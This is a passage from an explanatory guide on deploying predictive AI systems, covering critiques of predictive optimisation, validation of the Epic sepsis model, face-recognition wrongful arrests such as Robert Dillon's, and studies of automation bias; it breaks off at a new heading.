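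The harm also depends on what the deployer does with a suspicious case. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compares two fraud products from Thomson Reuters. One helps banks and shops spot unusual payments and can freeze them until staff review them. The other, Fraud Detect, scores applications for public benefits using less reliable data, including credit reports and social media, and automatically denies or suspends those it classifies as fraudulent. A false alarm from the first product delays a payment, but one from Fraud Detect can leave a family without food or medical care. A deployer that buys a system because it worked in another industry should check whether a flagged case leads to the same action in its own.

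### The case against predicting what individuals will do

Wang and colleagues make a much broader argument against "predictive optimisation", which means using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then using the prediction to make a decision about them. They argue that people should presume any such system is illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise. The definition excludes MiDAS, which looked for past fraud, and forecasts of customer numbers, which don't predict an individual's future. It includes the hospital software and COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing.

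"Against Predictive Optimization" raises seven objections to using predictions about people to make decisions about them. First, what the system predicts may not match what the decision-maker cares about. Second, a correct prediction may not lead to a useful action. A college may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but tutoring will not help if the student is moving to another city. Third, the training data may come from a different population. Fourth, many events in people's lives are hard to predict. COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, had 137 inputs but did no better than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and barely better than a formula with two inputs. Fifth, if two groups have different base rates, a score that means the same risk in both cannot also give both the same rate of false positives. Sixth, a proper appeals process uses up much of the money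 that automation saves. Seventh, people change their behavior in response to the score. One proposal would have ranked kidney patients by how long they were likely to live after a transplant, which would have given them a reason to let their kidneys fail while they were young.

Wang and colleagues looked for these flaws in eight important systems and found at least partial evidence for all 56 combinations of flaw and system. This is good evidence that the flaws are common, but some of it is circumstantial, drawn from similar products or the researchers' own reasoning. The study also did not systematically compare each system with whatever it replaced, so it cannot show that people would be better off without the system.

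Defenders of prediction reply that the alternatives are often worse. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased, and that written rules can be crude or favour groups with good lobbyists. Saxena and colleagues note that statistical predictions have outperformed clinical judgement on various health-care tasks. The hospital study also supports the defenders, since a model with a better target would have corrected far more of the bias than the doctors did.

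Other evidence favours human judgement. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff use a screening tool to help decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. Research cited by Wang and colleagues found that the tool's recommendations were more racially uneven than those made before it was introduced. The COMPAS result favours simple formulas. Most of the objections still apply to a formula with two inputs, because it also makes a prediction about an individual, but a defendant can at least see how it works and check the inputs.

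A proposal about joint replacements shows how hard the comparison can be. Kleinberg and colleagues suggested using a model to find the Medicare patients (mostly people over 65) most likely to die within a year of a hip or knee operation, and giving their operations to lower-risk patients. They estimated that replacing the riskiest 10% would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year. Wang and colleagues object that nearly four people would lose an operation for every futile one avoided. That is a serious harm, but their count leaves out the lower-risk patients who would get those operations instead. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much each patient would benefit, which the model does not predict.

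The two sides also disagree about whether developers can fix the flaws. Wang and colleagues say that technical changes cannot remove them, while Obermeyer and colleagues removed most of one bias by changing what the system predicted. This was possible because the hospital had diagnoses and blood tests as well as bills. Courts have no equivalent record of crimes that never led to an arrest, so the case against prediction is much stronger for courts than for hospitals. It is also stronger when the decision imposes a burden, such as detention, and the person cannot go elsewhere. Wang and colleagues agree that the stakes matter, and see little wrong with a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday. Their presumption against prediction is reasonable for decisions to punish people or take something from them, but it seems too strong for offers of help that people can refuse.

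### Writing the task down

A deployer can find many of these problems by writing down six things before buying or building a system. The table lists these for the three cases above.

| | Hospital programme | Starbucks | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision** | Who gets extra care | Who works when | Whom to accuse of fraud |
| **Target: what the deployer needs to know or achieve** | Who would benefit most | Enough staff, with hours people can live on | Who deliberately deceived the state |
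| **Stand-in** | Next year's medical costs | Match between staff and expected customers | Discrepancies in records |
| **Who gains** | Patients who already receive a lot of care | The company and its customers | The state, when it recovers money it is owed |
| **Who loses** | Ill patients who receive little care | Workers with unstable hours | Honest people whose records disagree |
| **Best alternative without AI** | Selection by number of chronic illnesses | Fixed shifts, changed only with notice | A call to the claimant and employer before any accusation |

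The deployer should describe the decision as a specific action, because "identify high-risk patients" leaves out what will happen to those patients. The deployer should also ask who could score high or low on the stand-in for reasons unrelated to the target, and then check some past cases. A hospital could ask doctors to judge the needs of a few hundred patients without seeing their scores, then compare the judgments with the scores. People who might end up worse off should help fill in the table, because a manager may not know how an unpredictable week affects a parent.

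The alternative to predictive software deserves as much effort as the software. Defendants miss court for many reasons, and research cited by Wang and colleagues found that reminders reduced missed appearances without anyone predicting who would fail to come. When places are scarce and nobody can predict merit well, a lottery among qualified applicants may be fairer than a ranking. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, US states used broad categories such as age and occupation, which people could understand, debate and plan around. Wang and colleagues also publish 27 questions for challenging a predictive system, and the answers can later go into an impact assessment.

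### Comparing the performance needed with the performance likely

A suitable task can still be too hard for an AI system. Saxena and colleagues developed a method for spotting "AI mismatches", cases in which a system would have to perform better than it realistically can. They studied 774 examples (261 cases of harm, 64 widely used applications and 449 industry case studies) and used them to develop seven grids, each with nine boxes that show higher or lower risk.

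A team first writes down the task, the prediction, the data and the benefit it expects. It then places the idea on three main grids. The first two compare expected performance with the minimum needed for the system to be useful and with the severity of errors. The third compares expected differences between groups with the importance of avoiding them. If the team is unsure, four more grids cover the quality of the data, important facts missing from it, how many errors users expect and tolerate, and how easily staff can find and correct errors.

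Allegheny County's screening tool needs to perform extremely well, because a false alarm can unjustly separate a family and a miss can leave a child in danger. The available records are too patchy for that. The county later used similar records for Hello Baby, which offers support to parents of newborns. Moderate performance is enough for this program, because a mistaken offer does little harm when parents can decline it, and families the model misses can still use services open to everyone.

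The evidence for the method is thin. About 20 researchers, five data scientists and three designers commented on the grids, and the team then applied them to six products, including the two in Allegheny County, whose problems were already known. It is much easier to put a product in the high-risk box after it has failed. Saxena and colleagues did not test whether teams make better choices with the grids, or whether two teams would place the same idea in the same box. The evidence for a newer toolkit has a similar gap. Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit*, surveyed 30 designers and interviewed 12, who found the toolkit clear and valuable, but this does not show that it prevented any harm.

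The grids also depend on whose needs the team considers. Saxena and colleagues define performance as how well a system meets a human need, which should expose the hospital's mistake about cost. But if Starbucks had defined the need as having enough staff for its customers, its software might have looked safe. The "who loses" row in the table above is a useful check on this.

### When to stop

A project should end before development or purchase if nobody can name an action that would help once the prediction is made, or if the task is impossible, like reading criminality from a face. It should also end if the measure standing in for the real target would wrongly expose people to serious harm and no better measure exists, if severe errors are likely to be common, or if nobody could catch and reverse such errors in time. If a simple rule does about as well as the model, the deployer should use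 the rule, because the people it affects can understand and challenge it.

Saxena and colleagues deliberately set no numerical limits, so deployers have to choose their own. Deployers should do this before they see a supplier's results, when they have less reason to excuse poor ones.

Other findings call for a different target or a milder action. The hospital software needed a new target, and Allegheny County found a safer use for similar data. Michigan could have used the discrepancies it found to decide which claimants to call.

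## Testing the system where it will be used

A system can have a sensible task and still perform badly where it is used. For example, the developer of a medical system may define the outcome differently from the hospital that buys it, and measures the system's accuracy on other patients, whose records were filled in by other staff. The Epic Sepsis Model shows how much these differences can matter. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to a large share of US hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for sepsis risk, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

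### The arithmetic of alerts

Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis alert on 10,000 patients, of whom 5%, or 500, develop sepsis. The alert has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 400 of them and misses 100. Its specificity is 85%, so it correctly raises no alert for 85% of the 9,500 patients without sepsis and wrongly flags the other 1,425. Staff see 1,825 alerts in all, and about 22% are correct.

If the same software goes to a hospital where only 1% of patients develop sepsis, about 5% of its alerts are correct.

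| | 5% base rate | 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 500 | 100 |
| True alerts | 400 | 80 |
| False alerts | 1,425 | 1,485 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 20 |
| Positive predictive value | 22% | 5% |
| Patients checked per case found | 4.6 | 19.6 |

The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

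Specificity would have to rise from 85% to 99.2% for half the alerts at the second hospital to be correct, assuming sensitivity stayed at 80%. A buyer can do this calculation in a few minutes with the developer's figures and the local base rate. The result is only a first estimate, because sensitivity and specificity also tend to differ between groups of patients.

Developers often advertise a different figure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold or the base rate, so it is useful for comparing models, but a hospital cannot work out from it how many of its alerts will be false.

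### How version 1 fell short

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for version 1 of its sepsis model, based on three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three independent studies covering 922,754 hospital admissions and found an AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, at the University of Michigan, the AUROC was 0.63 and the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. The model sent alerts about nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

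Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. This improves the test result but doesn't help the doctor. Singh thought Epic's definition was not the one that matters to hospitals and patients, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

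*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the study counted only the scores from before treatment began. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem in two county emergency departments in Houston. The median warning time was zero minutes, and half of the alerts about patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

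The model's performance also depended on the patients. Across nine hospitals in one study, its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to Malcom in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, possibly because sepsis is harder to detect in people who are already very ill. This weaker performance worked against the increase in positive predictive value that comes with a higher base rate.

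Differences in data entry are harder to notice. Before Mass General Brigham tested version 2, its staff had to match the model's inputs to their own records. They took a blank oxygen entry to mean that the patient was breathing room air. This is reasonable if nurses record oxygen only when they give it. On a ward where a blank can mean that nobody wrote anything down, the same rule could make very ill patients look healthier than they are.

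Conditions can also change after a successful test. In the three weeks after their first COVID-19 cases, 24 hospitals had 43% more sepsis alerts per day and 35% fewer patients, or about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue*. Many of the alerts may have been justified, since the patients who still came were probably sicker. Even so, a hospital that had planned its nurses' time around the earlier number of alerts could have run short of nurses.

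In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic said that the pooled studies mostly covered its first-generation models and that it already advises customers to validate and customise its tools locally. Both points are fair, but more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 of the sepsis model in August 2025.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It combines many decision trees, each built to reduce the errors of the earlier ones, and a hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it.

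In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it to their own patients. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
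|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Base rate of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that caught 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

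Version 2 was clearly better than version 1, which had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14% at the same sites. Version 2 also ranked patients roughly as well as Epic had reported (an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86). But at every site, at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not go on to develop sepsis.

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The thresholds differed even more, and Michigan would have caught fewer cases at Emory's threshold of 37 than it did at 14. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before patients arrive than sepsis that begins during a long stay. Michigan and Oregon, whose data came only from large specialist hospitals, had more of the second kind.

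The 60% figure leaves some patients out. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they count as misses, the model caught about 42% of all cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Doctors may have recognised many of the excluded cases without help, but the alert would still catch fewer sepsis cases than a hospital would expect from the 60% figure.

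The alerts were live during the study, which may have made the model look better than it was. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and the researchers used those orders as part of their definition of sepsis. They point out that sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels after the switch. This is only partly reassuring, because version 1 had already been sending alerts and could have had the same effect.

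The model had some value beyond what doctors already knew. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician's first relevant order. For the cases it detected, its median lead over the clinicians ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. The study did not measure whether the extra time saved lives.

### What counts as a correct alert

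A patient might set off an alert on Monday, when a nurse finds nothing wrong, and develop sepsis on Thursday. An analyst who counts by patient would probably record a success, because the model flagged someone who later had sepsis, but one who counts by prediction, and asks whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, would record a false alert.

The time window for counting an alert as correct can change the result greatly. In Houston, 31.4% of version 1's alerts were correct if sepsis at any time during the stay counted, but only 7.6% if it had to follow within six hours. For version 2, Wong and colleagues found that staff would need to evaluate 4 to 8 alerts to find one case of sepsis over a whole stay, compared with 21 to 35 with a 12-hour limit and 24 to 69 with a four-hour limit.

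In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran both counts on the same 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. They used version 2 with a threshold of 25 and no local tuning. For the count by patient, they took one score per stay: the highest in the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients without sepsis, the highest at any time. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. For the count by prediction, they checked at every hour of each stay whether sepsis began within the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

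Counting by patient makes the model look better partly because it ignores false alerts that patients with sepsis set off earlier in their stay. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home quickly, after a median of 4.7 hours in this study, so they have little time to trigger a false alert. But the drop in Boston was unusually steep. With a 12-hour limit, the AUROC was 0.74 or higher at every site in the four health systems. The difference may come from the lack of local tuning, the way the Boston researchers averaged their hourly results, or both.

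Counting by patient makes sense for a decision that staff make once, such as putting someone on a watch list. Counting by prediction is closer to what a nurse will experience when the system sends alerts that interrupt their work.

Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it first appears. Wong and colleagues recommend this and calculate that muting for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, though most of the remaining ones would still be false. But in Tuttle and colleagues' simulation, muting for eight hours cut the AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later correct ones. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should therefore test the system with muting switched on.

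The model's measured performance depends on the definition of sepsis, even when its scores stay the same. Dutta and colleagues compared version 2's scores from 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals against three standard definitions of sepsis. The positive predictive values in the table are for thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
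|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Official reports on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.94 for the same software in the same hospitals, depending on the definition of sepsis. The definition with the highest AUROC did not have the highest positive predictive value, because fewer than half as many patients met SEP-1 as met Sepsis-3. A hospital should choose the definition that matches the patients it wants to treat sooner. Sepsis-3, as researchers apply it to records, requires a doctor to have ordered a culture and antibiotics. If nobody suspected an infection, the patient does not count as a case, and the model's failure to flag them does not count as a miss.

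### Running the test

The deployer should write down the criteria for passing before anyone sees local results. The hypothetical hospital might require the alert to catch at least 60% of all sepsis cases, including those in patients who never get a usable score, with no more than eight checks per case found. It might also require the alert to identify sepsis a median of at least two hours before its own doctors do, because an alert that only repeats what doctors already know adds work without helping anyone.

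The test also needs enough cases. If the alert catches 60 of 100 patients with sepsis, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 50% to 70%. With 400 cases the range narrows to about 55% to 65%, but at MetroHealth's base rate a hospital would need some 22,000 visits to find that many. Nurses and patients should help to set the pass mark, because it cannot protect against a problem that nobody thought to measure.

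The first test, local validation, runs the exact commercial version on the hospital's own past records, from a period that the developer did not use for training. Somebody should also read a sample of the records to check that the database searches find the right information, as Mass General Brigham's researchers did with 35 records in their study. This test is quick and puts no patient at risk. Its main weakness is that old records can be more complete than live ones. A blood result that reached the ward at noon may be listed in the database under nine o'clock, when the nurse drew the blood, so the test would give the model the result three hours before the ward had it.

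The hospital should repeat the analysis for each important group of patients, because a good average can hide a bad result. In Boston, the threshold of 25 worked very differently by age:

| Age | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases of sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 35.2% | 99.2% | 54 |
| 34 to 69 | 58.9% | 91.1% | 445 |
| Over 69 | 67.1% | 67.8% | 550 |

The model missed nearly two-thirds of the young patients with sepsis and sent false alerts about nearly a third of the old patients without it. Its results differed much less by sex and race. Estimates for small groups are imprecise. With only 54 sepsis cases among young patients, the model's true sensitivity for them could be anywhere from about 24% to 49%. Such a check can also mislead if doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, because those cases will be missing from the records and the model may look equally accurate for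 everyone.

Performance can also vary by care setting, so each setting merits testing. At Mass General Brigham, the alert's AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital could reasonably switch the alert on in emergency departments and leave it off in intensive care.

Patel and colleagues advise each hospital to choose its alert threshold by net benefit, which weighs true alerts against false ones, instead of following Epic's general guidelines. If the doctors in the 10,000-patient example decide that finding one case is worth 19 false alerts, each false alert cancels out one-nineteenth of a true one. At a 5% base rate, the 1,425 false alerts cancel out 75 of the 400 true ones, which leaves a net benefit of 325. At a 1% base rate, the 1,485 false alerts cancel out 78 of the 80 true ones, so the alert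 is barely worth having. If the doctors think a case is worth only nine false alerts, the net benefit at the hospital with the 1% base rate is −85, and it would do better without the alert.

The hospital can repeat this sum for each possible threshold and pick the one with the highest result. The weights are a judgement about nurses' time, unnecessary antibiotics and delayed treatment. Reasonable people will disagree about them, so it is sensible to check whether different weights lead to a different threshold. Changing the threshold cannot fix a model that ranks patients poorly. At Mass General Brigham, the share of correct alerts never passed 50%, even at scores that few patients reached.

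The last test before staff see any alerts is a silent trial on live data, like the one UCSD ran with COMPOSER. Dutta and colleagues ran theirs at Mass General Brigham from March to August 2024, using a copy of version 2 that the hospital group had trained on patients from early 2023. A hospital should set the threshold before the trial, since a threshold chosen and tested on the same patients will look better than it is. A silent trial reveals missing data, late results and the number of alerts each shift would receive. It also prevents alerts from prompting the orders that researchers use to identify sepsis, provided that no older alert is running at the same time. The four health systems could not run a silent trial because they already depended on the model for patient care.

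A short silent trial can miss seasonal changes. The Boston data, for example, ran from mid-August to the end of October, so they included no winter. A review by researchers at Adelaide University found wide variation in how hospitals run these trials and a lack of clear guidelines (*Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, 2026). A buyer whose supplier mentions a successful silent trial should ask how long it lasted, which patients it covered and what counted as success.

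A silent trial cannot show how staff will respond or whether patients will benefit. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that linked the Epic model to better outcomes. After a hospital introduced alerts based on the model, the odds of death among patients with sepsis fell by 44%. But the study identified those patients from billing codes, and staff who were looking harder for sepsis may have found more mild cases, which would have lowered the death rate even if the alerts prevented no deaths.

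## Testing the people who act on its output

A silent trial can show how often a system is wrong, but not whether anyone will notice. Most deployers rely on a person, such as a nurse who examines the patient or a detective who checks an alibi, to catch the errors. This safeguard is sensible because people can find out things that the system's data leave out, but in practice they often just approve the system's answer.

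A person may fail to correct a machine's errors because of automation bias, the tendency to follow its output despite contrary evidence or to miss what it did not flag. Another reason is anchoring, or staying too close to the first answer one sees. A doctor who would have put a patient's risk at 20% might settle on 40% after seeing a machine's estimate of 60%. The person may also have too little time to check, face a penalty for overruling the machine, or have lost the skill to do the job without it.

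### How a face search produces a suspect

Police face searches depend heavily on human checking, because the software only suggests who a person might be. An officer begins with a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. The software converts the face into a template, a set of numbers that represents its features, and compares it with the templates in a database. It scores each comparison for similarity and lists the faces with the highest scores.

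If the software always returns a list, someone will rank first even when the culprit is not in the database and every candidate is innocent. If the culprit is on a list of 20 people, the other 19 are still innocent. A score of 93% means that two templates are close on the software's own scale, not that there is a 93% chance that both pictures show the same person.

Suppose the culprit is in the database in half of all searches, and the software ranks him first in 80% of those. In 100 searches, the top candidate will be the culprit 40 times and an innocent person 60 times.

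A threshold allows the software to return no candidates at all, but it works less well as the database grows:

expected false candidates = innocent people in the database × chance that an innocent person scores above the threshold

The table assumes that this chance is one in a million.

| Faces in the database | Expected false candidates | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
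| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 38,500,000 | 38.5 | Almost 100% |

The last row uses the size of FACES, a collection of mugshots and driving-licence photographs that the sheriff of Pinellas County, Florida, runs for at least 196 agencies. The figures date from 2022 and appear in *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), a legal complaint by the ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group. Some people have several pictures in FACES, so the false candidates would include fewer than 38 different people. A blurred picture could produce many more false candidates.

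To expect only one false candidate in every ten searches of a database that large, police would need an error rate of one in 385 million. They could get closer to that by raising the threshold, but they would then miss more correct matches, especially from poor pictures.

### The arrest of Robert Dillon

In August 2024 police arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The restaurant is more than 300 miles from his home, and he says he had never been to the town. The details in the table come from the complaint, except for the 93% score, which the trade publication Biometric Update reported.

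| Step | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | Police supplied a grainy image from the restaurant's cameras | Human: nobody rejected a picture that was too poor for a reliable search |
| Search | The software listed Dillon as a possible match, with a score of 93% | Machine: it gave an innocent man a high score |
| Reading the result | The lead officer treated the match as nearly certain | Human: he mistook similarity for proof of identity |
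| Other evidence | The suspect was said to be a regular customer, and number-plate cameras had not recorded Dillon's vehicles in the county around that date | Human: the officer did not follow up evidence that pointed away from Dillon |
| Photo line-up | A witness who had not seen the crime picked Dillon's photograph | Human: the officer counted this as independent support |
| Warrant | The application left out the poor image, the number-plate search, Dillon's denial and his different features | Human: the officer kept the judge from seeing the weaknesses in the case |

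This is one side's account, and News From The States reports that the city does not comment on pending lawsuits. If this account is right, people made five of the six errors, and avoiding almost any of those five could have prevented the arrest. The software's one error was close to its normal behaviour, since it is designed to find faces that look alike.

The least obvious human error is putting a suspect found by face search into an ordinary line-up. Police normally place the suspect's photograph among "fillers", pictures of people they know to be innocent, chosen because they resemble the suspect. After a face search, however, the suspect is there because he resembles the culprit, so he will usually look more like the culprit than the fillers do. In a line-up of six, a witness who guesses at random has a one-in-six chance of picking him, but a witness who looks for the closest face will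 probably pick him. That choice adds almost no new evidence because it relies on the same resemblance that the software detected.

Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks, but he told Good Morning America that it took nearly a year to clear the arrest from his record.

### Other Jacksonville cases and the courts

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which ran the search for the smaller Jacksonville Beach force, had drawn questions about FACES before. In 2015 its detectives used a poor photograph to look for a man who had sold $50 of crack cocaine. According to the ACLU complaint, the software rated Willie Allen Lynch a low-confidence match, but an analyst still told officers that he was the likely culprit. Lynch said that the match was false and that he could not get enough information about the system to challenge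 it.

More recently, the sheriff's office wrongly suspected Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, of stealing a car and had him brought to Jacksonville. He told Action News Jax that he was in jail there for more than 50 days; according to the complaint, it was nearly three months. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. They told the station that they had identified two cases, Richardson's and Dillon's, in which the sheriff's face searches helped point to the wrong person.

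The complaint lists 15 publicly known wrongful arrests after face searches in the United States, more than half of which involved a photo line-up. Police run more than 8,000 searches a month in FACES alone, so wrongful arrests may be rare relative to the number of searches. But the true number may be much higher than 15, because defendants who never learn about a face search can't attribute their arrest to it.

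In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled on a similar arrest. Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Judge S. Chad Meredith wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also denied the detective immunity at this stage. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether he is liable.

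The ruling leaves open what counts as corroboration in other cases. If a photo line-up is enough, police could satisfy the rule and still repeat most of the errors in Dillon's case. Detroit and Indiana have closed this gap by forbidding arrests based only on a face match and a line-up. New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that prosecutors must disclose any use of face recognition in a criminal case, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026). This gives defendants a chance to find errors, but only after police have charged them.

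Jacksonville Beach and Florence already had policies that treated a face match as a lead, not an identification. The Jacksonville Beach policy did not specify how good the picture had to be, what other evidence officers needed or what they should tell a judge. Writing "a human makes the final decision" into a policy gives that person almost no guidance on what they must do.

### How often people follow a wrong answer

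Unlike arrests, experiments can measure how a machine's advice affects people's judgement, because researchers know the right answer and can control the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. In both rounds, they had limited time for half of the images.

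The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall, but the researchers found an automation bias rate of about 7%, counting cases in which an expert had been right alone and then accepted a wrong estimate from the AI. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. Some of the changed answers may have had nothing to do with the AI, since experts do not always give the same answer twice and none of them repeated the task without it.

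The study also measured anchoring. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If an expert first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the expert has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. In a related analysis, researchers found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate, and more so under time pressure. Moving halfway is sensible when an adviser is independent and about as good as the expert. It becomes dangerous when people move just as far towards bad advice, so a deployer needs to measure errors as well as influence.

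Training and experience may help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

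In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and members of the public did so in 9.0%. For only the trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

It is hard to attribute the whole difference to military training. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The public also got only 52% of the practice questions right, close to guessing, against 77% for the cadets. The researchers adjusted for this, but people who barely understand a task have good reason to take advice. The cadets did respond more to being told that the adviser had been extensively tested, which suggests that staff can use information about reliability.

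Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations. People corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and those with a favourable view of AI also missed more errors. Deployers can easily reduce the first problem, for example by not requiring people to fill in a form to reject an answer when they can approve one with a single click.

Some medical experiments have found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists got 79.7% right when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced got 82.3% and 45.5% right, respectively. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than a usable product's would be, and no patient's health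 depended on the answers.

People also miss more of the cases that an AI fails to mark. In another study in the review, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The sample was small and contained unusually many AI errors, but the result suggests that staff using any system that marks suspicious cases may take the absence of a mark as reassurance.

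Experts doing their real work seem less prone to automation bias than most experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared 13 studies, nine of which found automation bias. Most of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, or gave experts a task unlike their own work. The few that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker bias. The other four studies found no bias, and all of them used experts and realistic tasks.

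This is a useful correction to alarming results from online volunteers. But 13 studies that vary in many ways cannot show that realism caused the difference, and the radiologists in the mammogram experiment were experts too. Experts in a study know that researchers are watching them, and few studies follow them through months of routine work. A deployer should expect its own staff to make fewer of these errors than online volunteers, but it should still measure how many they make.

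Too little trust in an AI system can be as harmful as too much. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked on difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. By contrast, in a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 105,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000.

Sánchez suggests that people work better with AI when they can easily check its output, for example by looking again at a marked spot on a scan. This is plausible but untested. Anyone can check a face search match by comparing two photographs, but a lookalike will pass that check. More useful evidence, such as where the person was that day, takes longer to get.

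### When people cannot correct the machine

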